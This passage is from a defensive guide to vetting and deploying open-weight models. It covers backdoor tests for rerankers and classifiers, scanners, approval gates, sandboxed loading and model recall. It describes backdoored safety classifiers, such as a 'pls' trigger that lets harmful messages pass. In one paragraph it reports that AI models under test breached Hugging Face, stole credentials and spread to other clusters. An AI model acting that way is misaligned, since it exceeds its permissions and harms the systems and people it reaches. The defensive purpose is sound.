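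Planted documents make the right answer clearer. An engineer writes 300 short passages with invented facts, such as which room holds the spare projector, and adds them to a test copy of 100,000 company passages. For each planted passage, the engineer writes one question that can be answered only from that passage. At 50,000 tokens a second, embedding the test copy takes about 17 minutes.

### Rerankers

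No one seems to have published a backdoor in a reranker's weights yet. The known attacks manipulate the documents being ranked. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) found that adding a reranker sharply reduced the success of earlier attacks with planted documents, but that an attacker with a copy of the reranker can adjust a document until it ranks highly. The closest published backdoor is in a recommendation system. In *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025), a poisoned language model learned to recommend any item with a trigger in its title. A poisoned reranker could presumably learn to favour passages that contain a trigger.

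An engineer can test a reranker for hidden behaviour by looking for ranking changes that nothing in the text explains. A reranker that scores each passage separately should produce the same ranking whatever order the passages arrive in, apart from near-ties. The engineer can also add a neutral phrase to a passage near the bottom of the list. If the passage jumps from 40th place to first, the phrase may be close to a trigger, or the reranker may be easy to fool. Either is a reason not to approve the reranker. The engineer should then compare the old and new versions on the same passages and read the cases where the best passage drops out of the top five.

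### Classifiers

For a classifier such as `injection-check`, the most dangerous failure is a missed attack. Hughes and colleagues trained language models to label messages as safe or unsafe, with the word "pls" as a trigger. In their strongest versions with 1, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the trigger made the models label every harmful message as safe. It worked 96% of the time at 70 billion parameters but only 15% at 8 billion, so size did not predict resistance. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) describes older attacks on text classifiers triggered by an inserted sentence or a particular grammatical structure. It also covers poisoned weights for BERT, a common starting point for small classifiers.

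The company should measure missed detections on attacks it has never published, because Gatehouse may have trained on the public collections. It should use its own cut-off of 0.9 and test harmless passages too.

A small classifier is also fast enough to test every possible single-token trigger. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, adding each one to 20 known attacks takes 600,000 runs, or 20 minutes at 500 a second. If one token gets most of the 20 attacks past the classifier, the company has found either a backdoor or a serious weakness. The search won't find a trigger that needs several words.

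### A minimum acceptance test

Before relying on any detector, the company should test it on a model with a known backdoor. Hughes and colleagues have released theirs, and so have Petrowitsch and colleagues. The company could also use the Gaperon models, which *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines. They have 1 to 24 billion parameters, and their backdoors come from the original training rather than later fine-tuning. If the detector misses a known backdoor, a clean result on chat-7b is weak evidence that the model has none.

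A reasonable minimum is 300 independent trials for each component, on the exact file and settings that will go into service.

| Component | One trial | What counts as a failure | Additional check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | A real question with its retrieved passages | A link, command, refusal or change of subject that the input doesn't explain | Comparison with the parent, or a trigger scan |
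| Embedding model | A question about one planted passage | The passage is not in the top 50 | Passage counts over 1,000 unrelated questions |
| Reranker | 50 passages with one known best | The best passage is not in the top five | Shuffled order and added phrases |
| Classifier | An attack from the private set | A score below 0.9 | 1,000 harmless passages and the single-token search |

If a model fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 - *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, so if 300 trials produce no failures, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

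Most components will fail occasionally, so the company should set its limits before it sees the results.

| Failures in 300 trials | Failure rate is probably below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 5.6% |
| 27 | About 12% |

The last row is realistic for Gatehouse's classifier, which missed 9% of attacks at a cut-off of 0.9 in the earlier example. The company might accept that rate if its current classifier does no better on the same attacks. An engineer should still read every missed attack, because an unusual word that appears in several of them could be a trigger.

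The 1% limit is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble the inputs the model will receive. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 300. If none of the 300 inputs contains the trigger, the test will produce no failures, even if the backdoor works every time the trigger appears.

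## How model scanning compares with container-image scanning

The acceptance tests cover the models but not the software that runs them. The document-search assistant also needs an inference library, Python and parts of a Linux system. Most companies would package these as a container image, a bundle of files that holds a program and nearly everything it needs, so that it runs the same way on any server. Security teams have scanned container images for about a decade, so many companies already have a working scanner when their first model arrives and may assume that it checks the model too.

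### How a container scan works

A container image consists of layers. The lowest usually come from a base image that someone else published, such as a small version of Linux. Each later build step adds a layer with the files it changed. Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025), in *Vexed by VEX Tools*, describe how scanners such as Trivy and Grype, both free, work through an image:

1. Fetch the image's layers and unpack them.
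2. List the packages in each layer, with their versions.
3. Look up every package in one or more databases of known flaws.
4. Report the matches.

Suppose the company's image contains version 3.1.4 of Jinja2, the library that runs chat templates. CVE-2024-56326, an entry in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws, describes a way to escape Jinja2's restricted mode that was first fixed in version 3.1.5. The scanner reports a match because 3.1.4 is lower than 3.1.5. It doesn't examine Jinja2's code or check whether the company's program uses the restricted mode.

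An engineer then has to rank the results. A CVE entry identifies a flaw but doesn't show whether to fix it first, as a speaker stressed at a July forum of the CVE Program (2026). Severity scores help, as does knowing whether attackers already use the flaw. Some publishers also attach statements, in a format called VEX, that a flaw in a package doesn't affect their product. Trivy and Grype can both apply these statements, according to Docker's *Scanner integrations*.

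Fixing a vulnerability found in a container image is usually simple. The engineer chooses a newer package or base image, rebuilds and runs the usual tests, which mostly pass because a security fix rarely changes what a library is for.

### How far container scanners agree

Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, ran the scanners Trivy, Grype and OSV-Scanner on 52,895 images. These images account for 84.7% of all recorded downloads from Docker Hub, the main public registry. The scanners found a known flaw in 96.3% of the images, but they rarely found the same flaws. Of 80.7 million distinct findings, all three scanners reported 2.7%, 66.8% came from one scanner alone, and the best scanner missed about a third.

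Some of the disagreement came from failed scans. Trivy stopped with an error on 20.1% of the images, mostly because parallel copies competed for the same cache. If those images were typical, leaving them out would raise the three-way agreement only to about 3.4%.

Two scanners can also appear to disagree when they report the same flaw under different identifiers. The Jinja2 flaw, for example, has a CVE number, a GitHub number and a third identifier from the security firm Snyk. Churakova and colleagues compared seven tools on 48 images and found that Trivy and Grype agreed most. Of all the flaws that either one reported, 69.4% appeared in both reports, or 76% when counting only CVE numbers. Tools that used similar databases also tended to give similar results, with a correlation of 0.88.

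The effect of the package list is less clear. When Churakova and colleagues gave Trivy and Grype the same list, made by Trivy, the scanners' results overlapped by only 10%. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found nearly perfect agreement between the same two scanners when both used one accurate list. That study tested code repositories, not container images, and a scanner may also fail to recognise the package names in another tool's list.

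The databases have become less complete. NIST adds severity scores and product data to CVE entries in its US National Vulnerability Database. Since 15 April 2026, it has given priority to flaws that attackers already exploit and those in federal systems or critical software, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026). It labels other entries "Not Scheduled", which means they don't automatically get scores or product data (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It also applied this label to its backlog from before March (NIST, 2026). Without product data, a scanner that relies on this database may not match a flaw to the affected package. Kapelinski and colleagues recommend running at least two scanners with different databases, and NIST's change makes that advice more important.

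### The two practices step by step

| Step | Container image | Model |
|---|---|---|
| What the scanner identifies | Packages and versions | File formats, loading instructions, templates and code |
| What it compares them with | Databases of known flaws | Lists of functions, suspicious patterns, the maker's original files |
| What a finding means | A package has a known flaw, which may not matter in this system | A file could do harm, and somebody has to find out whether it does |
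| Usual repair | A newer package and a rebuild | Another model or format, then new tests |
| When to rescan | Daily, because the databases grow | After a scanner update, a report of bad models or a change to the files |

Container scanners can work from package names and version numbers because package installers record them. Model weights have no such record. A digest identifies one exact file, so it can't specify a range such as "every version before 3.1.5".

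An inherited problem is much harder to trace in models than in container images. Kapelinski and colleagues found a flaw in the zlib compression library in 23,013 images and traced it to about 1.13 million others built on them. They could do this because an image keeps the layers of its base unchanged, with the same digests. Fine-tuning or quantizing a model rewrites its weights, so the new model's digests don't link it to the original. Anyone tracing a bad model has to use the publisher's description or compare the weights directly.

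There is also no general register of known-bad models to search. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes catalogues of AI flaws as fragmented. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) found only 40 public entries in one of them, the AI Vulnerability Database, all from 2022 and 2023.

The closest thing to a register is Insights DB, a database from the security firm Protect AI. In January 2026 it listed 16,977 Hugging Face models. Its entries are scanner findings, mostly about code that runs when a model is loaded. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* examined how programmers load 289 of the listed models and found that none was listed because of a backdoor. The database doesn't cover poisoned training data. Some entries may be false alarms, since the database includes YOLO11, whose harmless use of `getattr` also triggers other scanners.

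Programmers may not see the warnings that do exist. A Python developer can run pip-audit to compare a project's packages with known flaws, but the study found no mature equivalent for models. It found 3,757 of the listed models in code from 5,040 GitHub repositories. One of them, the sentiment classifier `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, appears in 449 repositories. Five of those repositories publish container images that include the model, but a container scanner has no package entry to match it with.

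The study also examined 554 places where code loaded a listed model in a way that could trigger its flaw. The safeguard was missing or off in 553 of them. That count probably overstates the danger because it includes `torch.load` calls that omit `weights_only`, which newer versions of PyTorch turn on by default.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVEs mostly shouldn't be assigned to models, because a CVE number should help users find and fix a particular weakness, whereas any model can leak training data or give wrong answers to hostile inputs. If a pickle file runs code, the fault is in the format or the library that loads it. Minutes of the CVE Board record a similar view, that most problems arise in applications of models and not in the models themselves.

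NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for weights with a deliberate backdoor, because people can track those weights as a specific artifact. The document-search company would most want to look up this case. NVIDIA suggests that checks on origin and integrity are often a better answer, but a company that approved the model last year would get no warning from them.

The repair depends on what is wrong with the model. Converting a pickle to safetensors or restoring the maker's chat template is as quick as updating a package in a container image, and the model behaves as before. If the weights are bad, the company usually has to replace the model, redo everything tied to the old one, and repeat the acceptance tests.

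A container image that passed a scan yesterday can fail today, even if its files haven't changed, because someone has published a new flaw. In Kapelinski and colleagues' data, images updated within the past year had a median of 414 findings, and older ones had 1,085. Rescanning an unchanged model every day with the same rules wastes time, but comparing the company's digests daily with those of newly reported bad files would be worthwhile and take little effort.

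### What carries over

The parts of container security that deal with identity work well for models. Container images and signed models both have a manifest and a digest. Container software checks digests as it downloads, and a company's own download script can do the same for models. In Kliukovkin's test of a 140-gigabyte model, hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the download time, while hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added 53%.

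Sigstore signs both images and models, using the OMS format for models. CycloneDX can list the Python packages and the model in one bill of materials, so the company has to check only one place when something goes wrong.

Admission rules, which decide whether a server cluster may start a container, can also be applied to models, but they can check only information available to the cluster before the container starts. If a start-up program then downloads the model from cloud storage, the rule has checked only a web address, and the files there may have changed. Kliukovkin's solution is for the cluster to fetch the model itself, by digest, as it fetches container images. This requires the model to be in a format the cluster can fetch.

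### Packaging models as OCI artifacts

The Open Container Initiative (OCI) sets the standard format for container images. Registries that follow the standard can also hold other kinds of content, called OCI artifacts. Docker explains that images and artifacts have the same structure, in which a manifest lists a configuration file and one or more layers, each with its digest.

ModelPack defines how to use this structure for models. It is a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which also looks after Kubernetes. A ModelPack manifest for Northfield's reranker might look like this, with some fields left out:

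```
{
  "artifactType": "application/vnd.cncf.model.manifest.v1+json",
  "layers": [
    { "mediaType": "application/vnd.cncf.model.weight.v1.raw",
      "digest": "sha256:5d2e86c7..." },
    { "mediaType": "application/vnd.cncf.model.weight.config.v1.raw",
      "digest": "sha256:a90f3b12..." },
    { "mediaType": "application/vnd.cncf.model.weight.config.v1.raw",
      "digest": "sha256:f17b04aa..." }
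  ]
}
```

A "raw" layer is the file itself, not an archive containing it, so its digest is the file's SHA-256 digest. The company can compare this digest with the list it already has.

With this format, the company can keep its models in the same registry as its container images, with the same access rights, signatures and deletion rules. A server can mount the model as a read-only folder, and several containers can share one copy. The engine and the model stay separate, so an engineer can update the inference library without repackaging the 140-gigabyte model.

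Docker's model format differs slightly from ModelPack, but its packaging tool can now also produce ModelPack artifacts, according to CNCF's *Advancing AI Model Interoperability with Docker and ModelPack* (2026).

The main overhead for large models is the first download. Kliukovkin compared a model packed as an ordinary OCI image with one stored as loose files in cloud-style storage, both on the same server.

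| 140-gigabyte model | First start | Later start on the same server |
|---|---|---|
| OCI image, mounted by Kubernetes | 76 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Loose files, downloaded at each start | 39 minutes | 41 minutes |

The first start took twice as long because the container software wrote the layer to a slow disk and then unpacked it onto the same disk. By the second start, the OCI route had taken slightly less time in total. But a company that rents a fresh server whenever demand rises would wait the 76 minutes each time. Kliukovkin tested a Kubernetes loading path that he wrote himself, and he used only one server, though he has published the data.

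Some of this overhead may be avoidable. Docker leaves model layers uncompressed because compression hardly shrinks weights, and it stores a single copy that the engine can read directly. Kliukovkin didn't test that format. For large clusters, *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads* (Qi, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) recommends Dragonfly, a system in which servers pass pieces of a model to one another so that 500 of them don't each download a terabyte from one registry.

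Correcting one line of the chat template inside a GGUF file turns the whole file into a new layer, so every server has to download all 4 gigabytes of chat-7b again. If the template is stored as a separate file in its own layer, only that small layer changes.

Packaging a model also doesn't inspect its contents. According to the project's own description (CNCF, 2025), ModelPack handles model files as "opaque binaries". Qi and colleagues, who help maintain ModelPack and related tools, list scanning weights for malicious content as future work.

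### One serving image, two scanners

Suppose the company builds one image that runs both Gatehouse's classifier and chat-7b. The image contains a Linux base, the Transformers library with its `kernels` package, both models, and a copy of llama.cpp that an engineer compiled from source. The table lists seven things that could be wrong with it.

| Problem | Container scanner | Model scanner |
|---|---|---|
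| Transformers 5.2.0, which a hostile `config.json` can make run code | Reports it, with 5.3.0 as the repair | Doesn't check libraries |
| A `config.json` that exploits this | Misses it | Reports it only with a rule for that field |
| A pickle file that steals passwords | Usually misses it | Usually reports it |
| An old llama.cpp with a memory flaw | Often misses it | Doesn't check libraries |
| A GGUF file that exploits the memory flaw | Misses it | Reports it only if it checks for malformed files |
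| A classifier that passes any document containing "kindly" | Misses it | Misses it |
| An older, genuine version of the classifier | Misses it | Misses it |

The first two problems, the outdated Transformers library and the harmful configuration file, are parts of one attack. The container scanner would report the library, and a model scanner might report the file, even if the other problem were absent. Updating Transformers stops the attack whichever scanner reports first.

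The compiled copy of llama.cpp is easier to overlook because no package installer recorded its version. The engineer can add it to the image's bill of materials by hand and have Trivy or Grype scan that list, though a match still depends on the vulnerability database having an entry under the same name. This matters because a flaw in the loader is the danger that the model scanner and the image scanner are most likely to both miss.

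Neither scanner can detect the last two problems. A digest check catches the older version, but only behavioural tests have a chance of finding the backdoor.

Keeping the model out of the image leaves most of the table unchanged, but it changes what each scan covers. Qi and colleagues describe a container that runs vLLM, another inference engine, and mounts a small Qwen model from a separate artifact. A scan of the vLLM image would not cover the model. Their example also refers to the engine as `latest` and the model as `v1`. A company copying it should replace both names with digests.

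### Can companies secure models "the same way" as software?

In 2023, Google proposed protecting models with the tools that already protect software. Training is like a build, because it turns inputs into an output, and training data is like a dependency. Google therefore recommended Sigstore for signing models and SLSA for recording how publishers train them, and wrote that "we don't need special ML extensions for SLSA". Qi and colleagues argue that reusing existing tools is also practical, because companies already have registries, access rules and people who know how to run them, while many still copy model files with scripts.

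Both arguments are convincing when a company wants to know who released a file and whether anyone has changed it, since a separate system for models would add little. However, Google admitted that more work was needed on describing datasets and parent models. The ready-made build services it suggested were also for training without graphics processors, which excludes most large models.

The comparison is weaker for finding flaws. Container scanning works because somebody else has already found the flaw, usually in readable code, and published the affected versions. Few people can find such flaws in model weights, and there is no agreed place to publish them. Google acknowledges that inspecting a model can't establish whether someone has added bad behaviour, and likens this to searching a compiled program for malware, which container scanning rarely requires.

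Signatures can't make up for this. Qi and colleagues write that a registry prevents model poisoning by checking signatures before it distributes a model. But that check only works if the poisoning happened after the publisher signed the model.

A company can also repair its own container image more easily than a supplier's model. It can rebuild the image in minutes once a repaired base is available. Google suggests that provenance records would help people quickly identify which models need retraining after someone finds a flaw in a training framework, but the company can't retrain Northfield's embedding model itself. It has to wait for Northfield or switch to another model.

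## Enforcing the checks and responding when one fails

An engineer can still load a model with one line of code and skip every check described so far. To prevent this, the company has to put the checks into a single path and make that path the only way for a model to reach production.

### The approval path

| Gate | Who is responsible | Record kept | What stops the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The team that wants the model | Purpose, data, permissions, exact commit, licence | No owner, or a source or licence that the company doesn't allow |
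| Quarantine | An engineer who runs the company's shared servers | Time of download, digest of every file | A file that nobody can account for |
| Verify | The same engineer | Source of the reference digests, signer's identity | A mismatch, or no signature where the policy requires one |
| Scan | A security engineer | Result for every file, with scanner versions | An alarm, error, timeout or skipped file |
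| Test | The team that will use the model | Test inputs, limits and results | A result outside the limits set beforehand |
| Approve | The system's owner and a reviewer from another team | Both names, any conditions, next review date | A missing record or an unexplained finding |
| Copy to the internal registry | The team that maintains the copying script | The company's signature and manifest | Any difference from the approved digests |
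| Verify at load | The operations team | A log entry for every start | A missing or invalid signature, or the wrong model or version |

Quarantine here means storage that no production system can read. In a small company, one person may look after several gates, but nobody should approve their own request.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LC LLM Model Download Decision Guide*, written for users of its supercomputers, starts in much the same way. Before downloading a model, users write down what it is for, where it will run, who will use it, what data it will receive and what it will connect to. Anyone who is unsure at any step has to stop and ask a security officer. Some answers end the process immediately. For example, the US Department of Energy doesn't allow DeepSeek's models on its systems, even as open weights.

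The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* ends with three questions, and a "no" to any of them pauses approval. Can the applicant trace where the model came from and what it was trained on? Did the model behave acceptably in realistic tests, including hostile ones? Does it have a named owner, a documented version and a review date? If read strictly, the question about training data would rule out a large share of open-weight models, so a company copying the list should decide how much disclosure is enough.

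An organization can enforce much of the checking by releasing models only after they have been scanned and approved. In AccuKnox's *Gate Model Adoption on a Pull Request*, a developer proposes a model by adding a few lines of text to a shared code repository. The scan report appears beside the proposal, and a reviewer approves the model by merging the change. A script copies the model to the registry only after the merge, so a developer who skips the scan has no model to load. HiddenLayer's *Securely Introducing Open Source Models into Your Organization* describes a similar process, with a request form and a company-wide block on access to Hugging Face. Both firms sell model scanning, but the process works with any scanner.

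A gate also needs an outcome between allowing a model and blocking it, and Tan and colleagues propose quarantine. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing and what would fix it, such as a safer format or a signature. If a test load then shows the file contacting an outside server, the gate blocks it. Engineers are less likely to try to bypass a gate when they know what to do next.

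A company that already runs dozens of models can't turn on every gate in one day without stopping some of those models. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* describes a gateway for hosted models whose operators first run new controls in "shadow mode", logging what they would have blocked. The same approach would work here for two or three weeks. The end date should be fixed in advance because a gate in shadow mode doesn't block unsafe models.

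### What organisations have published about their own process

No organisation seems to have published how many models it receives for approval, how long a decision takes or what the process costs. The University of Oxford and LLNL publish their procedures but no figures. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) covers models that other firms host, so there are no files to check. Tan and colleagues haven't yet measured delays or the cost of manual review.

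The large published numbers come from hubs and scanner vendors. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports about four million models scanned for Hugging Face. According to an announcement co-written by Dang, a HiddenLayer vice-president, Microsoft has third-party models scanned before it adds them to its curated Azure AI catalogue. Neither source shows what it costs a company to run an approval path.

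Scanning is probably a small part of the delay. Lan and colleagues, whose benchmark grew out of a production scanning pipeline, measured median scan times per file of 0.06 seconds for Fickling, 1 second for ModelAudit and 14 seconds for ModelScan. The main expense is likely to be staff time. If the company handles 40 new models and versions a year and each takes one working day, that is about two months of one person's time. The company should record the days from request to decision and the number of models stopped at each gate, since it can't get these figures from anyone else.

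### No direct route to a public hub

Production servers should load models only from the internal registry. If a server can also reach Hugging Face, one forgotten line of code can bypass all the checks and perhaps load a model from a re-registered account.

A connection to the hub can also carry stolen data out, as it did in the attack that JFrog reported. A server that depends on the hub can't start when the hub is down.

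Only the quarantine machine needs access to public hubs, and only for downloads. The firewall should block all outgoing connections from model servers except those on a short list. Blocking only Hugging Face isn't enough, because the same model may be available from Ollama, ModelScope or GitHub. Engineers who want to try new models can have a separate machine with public access, no company data and no company passwords.

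### A short policy

How strict the rules should be depends on what a model could do where it runs. Brandes (2026) turns this into a scoring rule in *The Custody Envelope Threshold*. The company scores each model from 0 to 3 for authority (*A*), meaning what the model could affect. It then scores three controls on the same scale: how firmly the model's identity is fixed (*I*), how well the company controls the model's entry (*G*), and how quickly the company can withdraw it (*R*). The model is acceptable if min(*I*, *G*, *R*) ≥ *A*.

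Suppose the company wants to let chat-7b send email, which gives it an authority of 3. The file is pinned and signed (3) and can enter only through the approval path (3), but engineers would have to remove it from each server by hand (1). The lowest score is 1, so the model fails, and a better signature wouldn't help. The company has to either add a central way to block the model or confine it to a test environment. Brandes, an independent researcher, hasn't yet tested the rule on real companies' decisions, but it is still useful for finding the weakest control.

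For every system:

1. Production loads models only from the internal registry, by digest.
2. Every model has a named owner and a review date within 12 months.
3. Nobody approves their own request.
4. A missing, failed or unfinished check counts as a failure.
5. A change to any file creates a new version, which goes through the whole path.
6. A new permission or data source for a system reopens the approval of its models.
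7. No version goes live until its owner has practised switching back.

For systems that hold secrets or can act, for example by sending messages, changing files or spending money:

8. The security team also has to approve the model.
9. The files come from the maker, with digests confirmed by a separate route, or from the company's own conversion of those files.
10. No Python code from the model's repository runs.
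11. Tools can only read by default, and a person confirms every destructive action.
12. Access keys expire quickly and cover only the task in hand.
13. The company can block the model on every server within an hour, and practises this twice a year.

The rules on tools and keys follow LLNL, which requires both before a model may use tools. Under Rule 6, if someone gives the document-search assistant permission to send email, its language model falls under the stricter rules even though no file has changed.

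### Exceptions

Some useful models will fail a rule. The head of security should grant exceptions, and the owner of the system should accept the risk in writing. Thirty days is a reasonable limit for an exception, with one renewal. The registry can enforce the limit by refusing to serve the model after the exception expires, provided it warns the owner a week before.

An exception should come with a compensating measure against the same danger as the missing check.

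| Missing check | Danger | What can compensate |
|---|---|---|
| The restricted reader refuses a pickle file | Hostile code | Conversion on a disposable machine, with a watched load |
| Nobody can confirm the first digest | Substitution | A comparison with copies that other organisations downloaded earlier |
| The acceptance tests are unfinished | A backdoor | A few trained users, no tools, and a person checking each answer |
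| The loading software can't be updated yet | A loader flaw | Only files that the company converted itself, on a separate server |

The company shouldn't grant an exception for a file with a confirmed malicious payload. The University of Oxford tells staff not to load such a file even if its publisher seems credible. If several teams ask for the same exception, the rule probably needs changing.

### Loading a model in isolation

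A scanner can miss hostile code, so the company should assume that some will eventually run and leave it nothing to steal. This command loads Gatehouse's classifier in a Docker container for a test:

```
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --user 10001 --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 16g --pids-limit 200 \
  -v /quarantine/injection-check:/model:ro \
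  loader@sha256:4be17a... python /app/load_test.py
```

The container has no network connection, so the code can't send anything out or fetch more instructions. The model folder and the container's own files are read-only, apart from a temporary folder that is deleted afterwards. The program runs without administrator rights, and limits on memory and processes stop it from overwhelming the machine. The command passes in no passwords or access keys.

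A production server needs a network to receive questions, but it can accept connections from the assistant without making any of its own. A separate program should hold the database password, fetch the documents and pass only their text to the model. On Kubernetes, the engineer should also switch off the access token that each container gets by default.

In Hugging Face's July breach, according to the security firm Elastic, a malicious dataset first made a processing program reveal local files, including secrets in its environment, and then ran code inside it. The intruder, which OpenAI later identified as its own models under test, collected more credentials and moved into other server clusters. An earlier attempt to reach the cloud provider's credential service had failed because the program could contact only approved addresses.

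Isolation limits the damage from hostile code and from flaws in the loader, though it prevents neither. Read-only files also stop a compromised server from swapping its own model. Isolation doesn't help if the wrong model was approved, and a backdoored model can still give users bad answers. A container shares the host's kernel, so a separate virtual machine is safer for opening an untrusted pickle file. Logs should be stored where the model's process can't change them.

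### Updating the embedding model

Suppose Northfield releases a new version of `embed-base` that handles accented letters better. The new version goes through the approval path while the old one stays in service. Because vectors from the two versions can't be compared with each other, the company builds a second index (the structure the database searches) beside the first.

1. An engineer creates an empty index and labels it with the new model's digest. The search program refuses to run if the label doesn't match the model that converts the questions.
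2. From that moment, every new, changed or deleted document updates both indexes.
3. The engineer embeds the 5 million existing passages for the new index, which takes about 14 hours at the speed assumed earlier.
4. The engineer runs a fixed set of questions against both indexes and compares the results.
5. The assistant switches to the new model and index together, through one setting, for 5% of users and then for everyone.
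6. The old model and index stay up to date for another 30 days.

For step 4, suppose the company has 500 real questions with known right passages. The old version puts the right passage in its top 50 for 462 of them, and the new one for 471. The new version finds 21 passages that the old one missed, but misses 12 that the old one found. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in six, so the test doesn't show that the new version is better.

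The engineer should still read the 12 losses. If nine of them are questions about part numbers, the new tokenizer may be splitting those numbers badly, and the warehouse staff will notice even if the average has improved. The reranker also receives different passages now, so the comparison has to include the assistant's final answers.

The University of Oxford asks for a rollback plan before a model goes live. For an embedding model, the plan works only if the old index is still current. If the company stops updating that index on the day of the switch and goes back to it three weeks later, three weeks of new documents will be missing, and documents deleted for legal reasons in that time will reappear. Keeping both indexes current takes few resources. With 2,000 new passages a day, the second model needs about 20 seconds of extra work a day, and the second index takes up about 15 gigabytes.

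### Recalling a model

Suppose a security firm reports that `pytorch_model.bin` in one commit of `embed-base` steals passwords when a program loads it. The file's SHA-256 digest begins `e41b90c7`. The company converted this file to safetensors in an isolated environment, and the assistant has run on the converted copy for two months.

The security engineer on duty first blocks the model's digest in the registry, along with the company's converted copy. This stops new loads, but a server that started last week still has the model in memory, so somebody has to stop that server too. The assistant can fall back on keyword search. Nobody should delete the files yet, because investigators will need them.

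**Finding the copies.** Hugging Face may remove the repository within hours, but this doesn't touch files that people have already downloaded, as Cornelißen pointed out about the models in the Malspark case. Files with the same digest have the same length, so an engineer can search a machine quickly by hashing only files of exactly that size:

```
find / -type f -size 437998572c -exec sha256sum {} + | grep e41b90c7
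```

Searching by digest misses copies inside archives, container images and backups, which need their own search. It also misses every conversion and fine-tuned version, because their digests differ, so the company needs the parent and conversion fields in its inventory to find them. The company should also check other commits of the repository, since earlier versions can be harmful, as in the Malspark case.

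**Deciding whether code ran.** The answer depends on how each copy was opened.

| Copy | What happened to it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original in quarantine | Engineers hashed it but never loaded it | No code ran |
| Original in the conversion container | The restricted reader opened it, with no network | Probably none ran; check the logs |
| Original on a researcher's server | An old script loaded it without restrictions | Assume that it ran |
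| Safetensors conversion in production | The assistant loaded it | No code ran, but the weights are suspect |

The cache folder on the researcher's server can show when the file arrived, which Tech Jack Solutions (2026) recommends as evidence. Elastic advises checking whether a model program started a command line or a download tool, read stored credentials, or contacted an unusual address, and whether those credentials were later used elsewhere. If the company has no logs from that time, it should assume the code ran.

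**Replacing credentials.** The company disconnects the researcher's server, revokes every password and key that was on it when the code ran, and issues new ones only to a rebuilt machine, because the attacker may otherwise collect the replacements. Tech Jack Solutions also recommends checking for added login keys and blocking the attacker's addresses for at least 30 days while logging every attempt to reach them, since a later attempt may reveal an overlooked infected machine. Hugging Face followed a similar order in July. It closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the exposed credentials, and then began replacing others as a precaution.

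**Rebuilding the index.** The 5 million vectors can't run code, but they came from weights that the attacker may have altered, and no tool can clean them. If the company still has an index built with an earlier model version that the attacker never touched, it can switch back at once. Otherwise it has to choose a clean model and re-embed all the passages, which are unharmed. Engineers should also check the past two months of search logs for passages that appeared suspiciously often, since employees may have acted on them.

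The incident record should state when the report came out, when the company saw it and when the last affected server stopped. It should also name the gate that should have caught the file. Suppose the search found seven copies but the inventory listed only five. The two missing copies were on research servers that could still reach the hub, so the company assigns one person to close that connection by a set date. A week later, an engineer repeats the search and tries to load the blocked file on an isolated test server, which should fail.
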